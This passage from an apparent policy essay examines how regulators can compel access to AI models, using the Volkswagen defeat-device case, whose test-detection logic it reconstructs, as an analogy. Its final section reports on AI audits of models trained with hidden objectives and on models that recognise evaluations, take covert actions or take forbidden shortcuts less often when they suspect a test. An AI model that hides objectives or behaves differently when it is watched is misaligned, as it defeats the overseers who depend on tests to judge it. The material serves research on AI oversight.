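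So far the providers have partly cooperated, and no refusal of a formal demand has been reported. In September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier, speaking for the Commission, told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model.

Officials are also considering more continuous access. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The Commission is still asking how long evaluators should stay, who would settle disputes over the scope of their work, and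 when a company could delay or redact their findings.

Martino Lena thinks access alone will miss the provider's decisions about what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. The law doesn't require providers to identify these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. The Office could already learn about some of them by asking the right questions under Article 91, but companies' answers would be hard to compare without shared terms.

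### The position in the United States

The federal government tests advanced models under a voluntary framework. On August 4, 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the updated version. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use or who the government's "trusted partners" are. He accepts that the government should hide details useful to attackers, but sees no reason to keep basic definitions secret.

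A secret test can still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, so Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework this opaque is worse than none. But he is right that it gives outsiders very little assurance, because they cannot tell a thorough test from a favour to a well-connected company. It is also unclear how voluntary the testing is. The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, so developers may not feel free to decline.

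California and New York regulate through disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its requirements were due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the state a general right to inspect a model's weights.

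Both laws also exempt trade secrets, according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer can black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but it must describe the type of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The developer makes the first decision about what is secret, but keeping the original is still useful because an investigator could subpoena it.

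A bill in Congress would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them. They would have to provide whatever the programme needed on request, which could include the code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture and training. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

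This access clause is about as broad as the EU's, but its sanction is simpler. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Without such a law, a federal agency that wants to compel a developer to hand over a model's weights needs an investigation within its existing powers and a subpoena or similar demand. The CFTC ended up in roughly the same position with trading code.

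### Whether forced disclosure takes property

Any American access law would have to comply with the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause.

Elon Musk's company xAI relied on that idea in December 2025, when it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. This law, which is separate from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, how the developer collected and modified them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Hattingh notes that the law applies to models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

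xAI made the argument in two forms. The more ambitious one is that publication destroys a trade secret completely, so that a law requiring it is automatically a taking. The other asks a court to weigh how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government has taken. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won with the first argument in a trade-secret case. He thought the second more orthodox, but doubted that a high-level summary would cost xAI much. A company can say that it filters its data, for example, without revealing the rule it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries.

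On March 4, 2026, a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that the required summary threatened any trade secret. Musser (2026) reports in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that an appeal was pending in June, and he expects the takings argument to return when a law demands more detail. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, although the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. That is the only time a court has struck down an entire statute on takings grounds.

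A company would have a much stronger claim against a law that forced it to publish its model weights than against one that required a summary of its training data. Musser points out that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their work. A mathematical process produces weights, so they lack the human author that American copyright requires. Forced publication would destroy the weights' trade secret protection and let competitors run the model.

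A confidential inspection keeps the secret, so the argument that disclosure destroys the property fails, and the company has lost little under the balancing test. Hattingh counts it in xAI's favour that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need with less harm. That point helps xAI challenge a law that requires publication, but it would weaken a company's case against a confidential inspection.

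The government's legal risk comes from how it uses the material afterwards. Monsanto had a claim because the EPA wanted to use its data to approve competitors' products after the law had guaranteed that the data would be kept secret. An AI regulator would face a similar claim if it learned a developer's training method during an inspection and passed it to a competitor or to a government team building its own model. A statute can avoid most of this risk by allowing the material to be used only for the evaluation.

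As another precaution, Musser suggests that the government not promise secrecy. A company that hands over data without such a promise has less reason to expect the data to stay secret, so the government can more easily defend a later decision to publish it. Scholars disagree about whether this would work, since the government may not be able to make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. The approach might suit reports on safety tests, which the public could one day need to read. It is a bad choice for model weights, because a regulator has little reason ever to publish them, and refusing to promise secrecy would give every developer a good reason to fight the inspection.

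Musser's suggestion of a compensation procedure is more useful here. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court. The Takings Clause requires payment for a taking but doesn't forbid the taking itself, so a court has less reason to strike down a law that already gives companies a way to get paid. Musser adds that courts have sometimes excused the government from paying in emergencies and have given states more leeway to protect public health.

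### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from each other's companies. Under Article 8.73 of the agreement between the EU and Japan, neither side may require the other's companies or citizens to hand over their software's source code or let officials inspect it. FFII, a group that campaigns on software law, objected to the clause in 2018, before the agreement took effect. It argued that regulators need source code to catch companies that program their products to mislead inspectors, as Volkswagen had.

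The clause has exceptions for competition law, intellectual property and government procurement, and another article covers financial regulation. None of these obviously fits a safety regulator that wants to examine an AI model. The regulator would have to use the agreement's general exceptions, which protect aims such as health and public order. Those exceptions have conditions, such as that the measure must be necessary and must not discriminate arbitrarily. FFII thought these conditions made the exceptions too weak to rely on.

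FFII's reading of the text is fair, but the clause would do little to protect an AI developer from Article 92. It covers only software owned by someone from the other party to the agreement, so an American company cannot use it against the Commission. A Japanese company would have to get its government to bring a dispute, because the agreement gives private companies no right to sue under it. The clause also refers to source code, which on an ordinary reading does not include model weights. The CFTC had to define "source code" specially to bring parameters into its rule. A Japanese developer might therefore have grounds to withhold its training code, but the Commission could still demand the weights.

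The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has better rules on regulators' access to source code. Article 19.16 forbids governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. But it allows a regulator or court to order a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

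A subpoena like the CFTC's fits easily within that exception, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before releasing a product might not. If Congress passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a Canadian developer could complain that the United States was demanding code as a condition of entering the market. The government would probably reply that each evaluation is a specific examination, and its case would be stronger if it asked for code only when a particular test required it.

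## Choosing what to examine: emissions tests and the software that cheated them

An authority that can compel access still has to decide what to ask for. Long before the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, car regulators had chosen to measure exhaust emissions in a laboratory and to rely on each manufacturer to describe how its engine software worked. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test, and the company left this out of its description. Regulators missed it for about six years. They found out because a university team measured the exhaust of three cars on the road, not because anyone had read the code.

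### A test that every carmaker knew in advance

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States. According to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, the manufacturer runs a fixed set of tests and submits the results. The EPA then repeats the tests on some of the cars, which it picks either at random or because it has a reason to look at them.

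During a test, the car stays in place with its wheels on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road, and the driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American test imitates city traffic, lasts about 31 minutes, and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. Four other tests imitate highway driving, aggressive driving, cold weather, and hot weather with the air conditioning on.

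The EPA publishes these conditions so that any laboratory can check a result and every manufacturer faces the same test. But each manufacturer then knows exactly how its car will be tested, and a modern engine computer already reads the speed, the temperatures and many other signals that its software could use to tell a test from a real drive.

A defeat device uses those signals to weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) divides the device into two parts. One detects signs that rule out a test, and the other then changes how the engine runs.

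In Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, General Motors' engine computer relied on only one signal, whether the air conditioning was on. Official emissions tests at the time took place with it off. When a driver switched it on, the computer gave the engine a richer mixture of fuel and air, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors had to recall about 470,000 Cadillacs and pay an $11 million fine.

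This was a crude way to detect a test, since plenty of people drive without air conditioning. But a defeat device can still work despite that kind of mistake, because treating a real drive as a test only makes the car run cleaner than the manufacturer wanted, while treating a test as a real drive makes the car fail.

### How Volkswagen's software ruled out a test

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that the United States limited much more strictly in the 2000s. An engine can reduce NOx by taking some of its exhaust back in, but this creates more soot and puts more strain on the filter that catches it. According to a New York lawsuit cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when it had to last 120,000.

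In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers borrowed the idea of a two-mode engine program from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. When some of them objected in the autumn of 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

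Simplified, the logic that Contag and colleagues reconstructed from the software looks like this:

```
at start-up:
    if temperatures and air pressure are within limits: mode = test
    otherwise: mode = road
while driving, for each official test:
    if the distance covered doesn't fit the time elapsed: rule that test out
if no official test is left: mode = road
use the parameters stored for the current mode
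```

One version of the software started in test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil were each between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which excludes starts above roughly 2,000 metres. Almost any start meets these conditions, on the road as well as in a laboratory, so nearly every trip began in test mode.

The software detected official tests mainly by comparing time and distance. For each test, it stored two curves that gave the shortest and longest distances a car following that test could plausibly have covered at each moment. Once a car's distance fell outside this range, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip, even if the distance later returned to the range.

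A car driven at a steady 120 km/h on a motorway covers 20 km in ten minutes. On the US city test it would have covered about 6 km by then, so the software rules that test out. The US highway test averages about 77 km/h, or about 13 km in ten minutes, so the software rules that out too. Once the distance no longer fits any test, the car switches to road mode.

The earliest software in which Contag and colleagues found bands dates from May 2007 and had five. Later versions had seven and then ten. Some bands followed an official test so closely that it is hard to think of an innocent purpose for them. Before the bands, the software used cruder checks, such as a timer and a count of engine revolutions.

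The calculation produced a single value, 1 for a test and 0 for the road. Other parts of the engine program read this value and chose between two sets of parameters. The choice could change, for example, how much fuel the engine injected or how much exhaust it took back in. According to the plea agreement, a car in road mode sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the limit allowed. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the maximum at 40 times the limit.

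The cars started nearly every trip in test mode, and in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary drives and that the exhaust system couldn't take the strain. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers then decided that the cars should start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test.

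They added a check on the steering wheel to make that recognition more reliable, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, the software ruled out some of the tests if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off centre for a second.

A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later, through a 2014 update installed during maintenance, into cars already on the road. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars. An examiner who had studied the software before the update would have missed the check, which is one reason to confirm that the version examined is the version in use.

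### How road measurements exposed the cheating

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, started the investigation to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, not to look for fraud. It hoped to use European diesels sold in the United States as evidence, and in November 2012 it asked for proposals. Thiruvengadam (2019), in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, recalls that his team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of $193,662 with several options and received about $69,387.

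In the spring of 2013, the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on highways, in city traffic and in the hills outside Los Angeles. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* without naming the brands, which are given in Thiruvengadam's slides.

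| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx on the US city test in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills | Not among the two cars tested |

The laboratory results made the road results hard to explain away. A broken emission system would probably have failed both tests, and the team had already checked the cars for fault codes. The engines were warm when the road tests began, which should have lowered NOx emissions, since these are usually higher after a cold start. The BMW met the limit on most of the same routes, so a diesel could comply in ordinary driving.

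A gap between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating. Even the BMW went far over the limit in the hills. Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, later said a difference of three to four times over a whole trip would not surprise him, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). Thiruvengadam adds that the team did not find a defeat device and could not have identified one with data from three cars.

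Contag and colleagues say this kind of software is nearly impossible to discover during an emissions test because the testing is black-box. That is true of the official test, but the university team's road measurements were also black-box, made without code, documents or help from Volkswagen. They succeeded because the software had no stored driving profile that matched a drive up Mount Baldy. The official test's predictability was therefore a bigger weakness than its lack of access to the software. Examiners of AI models should worry about predictability too, since some models recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

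Finding the cause of the gap took much longer than detecting it. CARB worked with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen formed a task force to answer them, and supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. Thiruvengadam reproduces an internal email in which Oliver Schmidt, who handled environmental compliance in the United States, wrote, "It should first be decided whether we are honest."

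Over the next year, Volkswagen offered the regulators explanations and software and hardware "fixes" that did not address the real cause. It announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On September 3, 2015, almost sixteen months after the university's report, its engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they admitted that the cars had a second set of calibration values meant to run only during certification tests.

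The two regulators made the case public on September 18, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies. It had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company spent billions more to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

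Access to the software could plausibly have shortened those sixteen months. By the summer of 2014, the regulators had a precise question: why did the same car emit so much more outside the laboratory? An engineer with the code and parameters could have traced everything that affected exhaust recirculation and found the value that switched it. Comparing the software before and after the 2014 update would have exposed the steering check, which has no obvious use in an engine program.

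The same access would have been much less useful before the road tests. Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, documents its software in "function sheets", and the one for the Passat is 8,771 pages long. The logic that recognises a test is on page 3,102, under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition". A reader with no reason to suspect cheating would probably have thought it was meant to make the engine quieter.

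### What the code showed afterwards

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could search on a large scale. Contag and colleagues got most of their Volkswagen firmware from the company's website for repair shops and the rest from car enthusiasts who modify engine software. The enthusiasts also traded the function sheets and the files that show where each parameter is stored.

The team wrote a program called CurveDiff that searches firmware for the time-and-distance check without running the firmware. The program first finds a standard function that reads values off a stored curve. It then looks for a band, which is a place where the firmware calls this function on two different curves for the same moment and checks whether a third number lies between the results. Finally, it extracts the two curves, converts each published test's speeds into distance, and compares the curves with the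 tests.

The researchers tested 963 versions of the firmware. Twenty took too long and 19 failed at the first stage, leaving 924. CurveDiff found a defeat device in 406 of these (44%). It averaged 105 seconds per version, which the researchers put at no more than a hundredth of the time a laboratory test takes. UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) mentions a year of investigation behind the tool, which that comparison leaves out.

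The 44% is not the share of Volkswagens that cheated, let alone of all cars, because one model can have many firmware versions and the researchers had to use those they could find. They also had to match versions to models using parts dealers' websites, which may contain mistakes.

CurveDiff would not have found the defeat device in the Fiat 500X, because the device used a timer and CurveDiff looks for bands. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A week later, a German environmental group alleged that the 500X's emissions were excessive. Contag and colleagues examined the car's firmware by hand and found the timer but no bands.

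The Fiat has a catalyst that stores NOx and fills up within five minutes. The engine must then burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clean it. The software had two schedules for this cleaning, which Bosch's documentation labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, only the real-driving schedule could start one, and the car cleaned its catalyst less often. Europe's standard test at the time lasted about 20 minutes.

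Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published. The firmware the researchers analyzed came from a tuning site that sold it as an unmodified original. But their findings agreed with tests by Germany's vehicle authority, and the labels are hard to reconcile with the company's statement.

The timer shows how little a manufacturer would have to change to evade a tool like CurveDiff. Software could also recognise a test from its pattern of speeds or engine loads, or from the temperature of the laboratory. The researchers hoped to catch more of these methods by tracing which sensors can influence the emission controls, but they had not built a tool to do this. A clean result from CurveDiff therefore means only that the firmware probably doesn't contain Volkswagen's kind of check.

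The function sheets were leaked copies, so the researchers could not be certain they were authentic, although the key parts they checked matched the firmware. A regulator that could demand the documents from the manufacturer would avoid this problem and much of the detective work.

### Bosch's code and the carmakers' parameters

Bosch wrote the code in these engine computers and sold the computers to Volkswagen and Fiat, which then adjusted thousands of parameters for each model. Contag and colleagues found no sign that the carmakers wrote any of the code, and concluded that Bosch created both defeat devices and the carmakers switched them on.

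Court records complicate this account. The plea agreement says that Volkswagen employees and staff of an engineering company in Berlin designed and implemented the software function. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering firm IAV agreed to pay $35 million for helping to design, test and implement the cheating software. The earlier account and the court records can both be true if Bosch programmed what its customer had designed, as the words "customer-specific" in the function's name suggest.

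The division of labour affects what an examiner can learn from the code, whoever had the idea. The code contained a general method for comparing a trip with a set of curves. The curves, the temperature limits and the Fiat's 1,600 seconds were all parameters. Someone who received only Bosch's code could have seen that the engine might behave differently on some trips, but not that those trips were the official emissions tests.

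The code could also have wrongly suggested that a car was cheating. In 73 of the 406 versions, including one for the Amarok pickup truck, the parameters made every band impossible to satisfy, so the comparison could not recognise any test. The firmware still contained the code for cheating, but the carmaker had not turned on this part of it.

The same thing happened one step later. In 268 versions, the code allowed test mode to change how much exhaust the engine recirculated. The parameters confirmed that it did in 247 of them. For the other 21, an examiner who relied on the code alone would have reported an effect that the parameters did not support.

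The parameters were not enough by themselves either. Without the code, an examiner would see a pair of curves only as two lists of numbers, and could not tell that one axis is time, the other is distance, and a car that stays between the curves produces cleaner exhaust. A demand for access to an engine computer should therefore name both the code and the parameters, along with the documents that explain them, and should go to the supplier as well as the carmaker.

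### What carmakers already had to disclose

American carmakers had a duty to disclose this kind of software long before 2015. A manufacturer applying for a certificate must describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device". The term covers any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and changes the emission controls in response.

Many devices that adjust a car's emissions controls are legitimate. For example, an engine may need to reduce exhaust recirculation temporarily to avoid damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal use is an illegal defeat device unless it fits one of four exceptions: the official tests substantially cover the conditions in which it operates, it protects the car from damage or an accident, it works only while the engine is starting, or it serves an emergency vehicle. The EPA notes that bad design can also result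 in an illegal device, even if no one intended to cheat.

The agency had developed these rules in response to earlier cases. It announced in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars with defeat devices. Two years later it brought a case against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. After cases against Ford and Honda in 1998, it wrote to manufacturers insisting that they disclose and justify every device.

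Volkswagen's staff met officials and described the emission system in detail, but left out the test-recognition software that the engine needed to pass. The EPA later gave the inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud: diesel cars were too small a part of the market to deserve special attention, Volkswagen had concealed the software, and the agency relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no obvious warning sign. They had also assumed that American penalties were high enough to deter anyone from cheating.

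A duty to disclose is still useful because it makes silence an offence. Once the regulators could show that the software existed, Volkswagen could not defend it as an ordinary engineering choice nobody had asked about. But the duty helps detect violations only if someone checks the company's answers against something the company does not control. The European Commission's written requests to AI providers have the same limitation.

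### Whether outsiders may read the software

Independent researchers might have provided such a check, but American copyright law discouraged them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in people's own cars. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and EFF had asked for one that would make independent research on vehicle software clearly legal.

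The EPA opposed the proposed exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office lists the agency's letter under July 17, 2015, two months before the Volkswagen case became public and while the agency was still seeking an explanation from the company. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office* quotes the agency's concern that exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act". The EPA also expected them to make it harder to act against companies that sell products for disabling emission controls.

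This worry was reasonable, since people do modify engine software to get more power even though it makes the exhaust dirtier. But the Clean Air Act already prohibited tampering with emission controls, according to the text reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Vehicle Owners Given Legal Access to Computer Software in Their Cars*. The EPA could have supported an exemption for reading the software and kept prosecuting people who changed it illegally. Its position protected the manufacturer's code from the people most likely to study it, and the enthusiasts the agency was worried about later turned out to have the documents that explained the cheat.

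After the scandal broke, EFF argued, fairly, that copyright law had shielded Volkswagen's code from watchdogs. But a copyright exemption probably would not have exposed the fraud much earlier. When the independent researcher Felix Domke found the part of a Volkswagen's software that recognized emissions tests, the scandal had already told him there was something to find. *Software Defined Emissions* (Domke 2016) still compares the work to finding a needle in a haystack of 17,000 elements.

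In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress adopted exemptions that included vehicle software (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2015). Exemptions last three years. The October 2024 renewal kept those for vehicle repair and security research, so they remain in force in 2026. They let people bypass a digital lock without breaking copyright law, but they don't require a manufacturer to hand over code or explain it.

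### Making the tests harder to predict

In September 2015, within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car in any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. It began to vary the standard tests, invent new ones and measure exhaust on the road. Because it did not announce the details in advance, software designed to recognise the published tests was of little use against these.

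The new approach soon led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017, of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups from 2014 to 2016. The inspector general's outside experts considered this special testing the key protection against defeat devices. The audit found the EPA's controls effective overall, but recommended that the agency formally include the new tests in its programme.

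A legal limit is harder to base on a surprise test. Carder pointed out in 2017 that the United States had no on-road emissions standard for cars, so a high reading on the road gave the EPA a reason to investigate but was not itself a violation. The agency still had to find the cause, which required the manufacturer's disclosures or the software.

The European Union was already working to add road tests to its approval rules before the scandal. ICCT (2014) collected road data from 15 diesel cars, most of it from members of the working group preparing the change. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, then lowered this to 1.43 times and later reduced it further. Manufacturers must also give the approval authority a confidential description of any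 strategy that changes the emission controls, which brings Europe closer to the American disclosure rule.

The EU also strengthened its enforcement. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to order recalls itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. The next set of limits, Euro 7, became law in 2024, and new types of car must comply from November 29, 2026.

A road test with published rules can become predictable too. The European rules specify how long a trip must last, how much of it must be in town, on country roads and on motorways, and which temperatures count. Manufacturers could dispute every failure as unfair if there were no such limits, but the limits also let their engineers know roughly what to expect. Traffic, weather and the route still vary too much for software to recognise the test by a narrow band of time and distance.

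## What access to a model's internals adds to an AI audit

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions but didn't reveal the cause. Auditors of AI models also have to decide how much access they need. Since 2025, researchers have studied this question by planting a secret in a model and asking other people, or an AI agent, to find it. Samples of the training data and permission to train the model further have clearly helped. Tools for reading the model's internal activity have helped less consistently.

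### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access, the usual arrangement for outside auditors, is not enough.

One limit of testing a model without white-box access is the number of possible inputs. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible prompts just ten pieces long. An examiner can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of, and a model that misbehaves only after an unusual phrase will probably pass. An examiner with white-box access can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output, to find changes that move the model towards a failure.

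Queries also test the model and its safety filters together, so an examiner may not be able to tell which one blocked a request. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues mainly compared which techniques each kind of access makes possible. But an examiner can use a technique and still learn nothing useful from it. To test whether a technique works, researchers need to give an examiner a model with a fault that they know about and the examiner doesn't.

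### Models with a planted secret

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test as a game. A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to avoid revealing this objective. If a reward model overrated long lists, for example, the language model would write long lists whether or not they helped the user. Other teams then had to find the objective.

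*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The teams tested the model's behaviour, analysed its internals and searched its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

One team's failure is weak evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. But it makes sense that the data would help, because the red team had trained the objective into the model, and the data was a natural place to look for traces of it. The game is therefore a better argument for outside-the-box access than for reading a model's internals. A real audit would also be harder, because the training data would be vast and nobody would have told the examiner that there was something to find.

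AuditBench repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two training methods for each behaviour, then two further methods to train the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models. The examiner, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

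With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The same technique without the second model did no better than chat, so the variety of the openings probably explains the improvement.

The white-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the agent's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%.

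Tools sometimes produced the right evidence without helping the agent, because the agent hardly used them, could not separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn a good clue into a good guess. A human specialist or a stronger agent might get more from the same readings. The label "black-box" also slightly understates the access the winning tool needs, because the tool bypasses the chat format and public chatbots don't normally let users do that. An examiner who wants to use it should ask for access that allows this.

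Internal measurements did better in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They compared each model's internal activity with that of a group of reference models and ranked the patterns that the reference models did not explain. The pattern matching the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

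However, for this analysis the researchers compared conversations in which the model was already pursuing its objective with ordinary ones. An examiner who had the first set could have found the name of the dessert by reading it. The method would be much more useful to an auditor if it worked before anyone had seen the behaviour.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, is a harder problem for examiners than planted secrets, which are at least stable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,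 according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, according to the model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

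The 96% and the 43% measure different things, so they do not conflict. UK AISI counted runs of one test in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity across a set of audit conversations and counted the conversations in which an AI judge connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. As cheema complains, the system card has little or no information about how those choices changed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much.

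An examiner who reads only what a model writes will miss some cases in which the model recognizes that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, written reasoning revealed awareness at a rate of 0.8% and internal measurements at 6.5%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

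Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

### How far the comparison with a defeat device goes

Like a Volkswagen with a defeat device, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI showed this by editing the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

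*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Claude models could complete a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added one sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested the sentence on a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

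Volkswagen's engineers designed software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone designing it to. Apollo Research attributes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, to a general skill in reasoning about circumstances, which training develops because it helps the model pursue its goals. A developer can therefore discover test-dependent behaviour in its own model, and an investigator who searches its emails for an engineer who designed that behaviour may find none.

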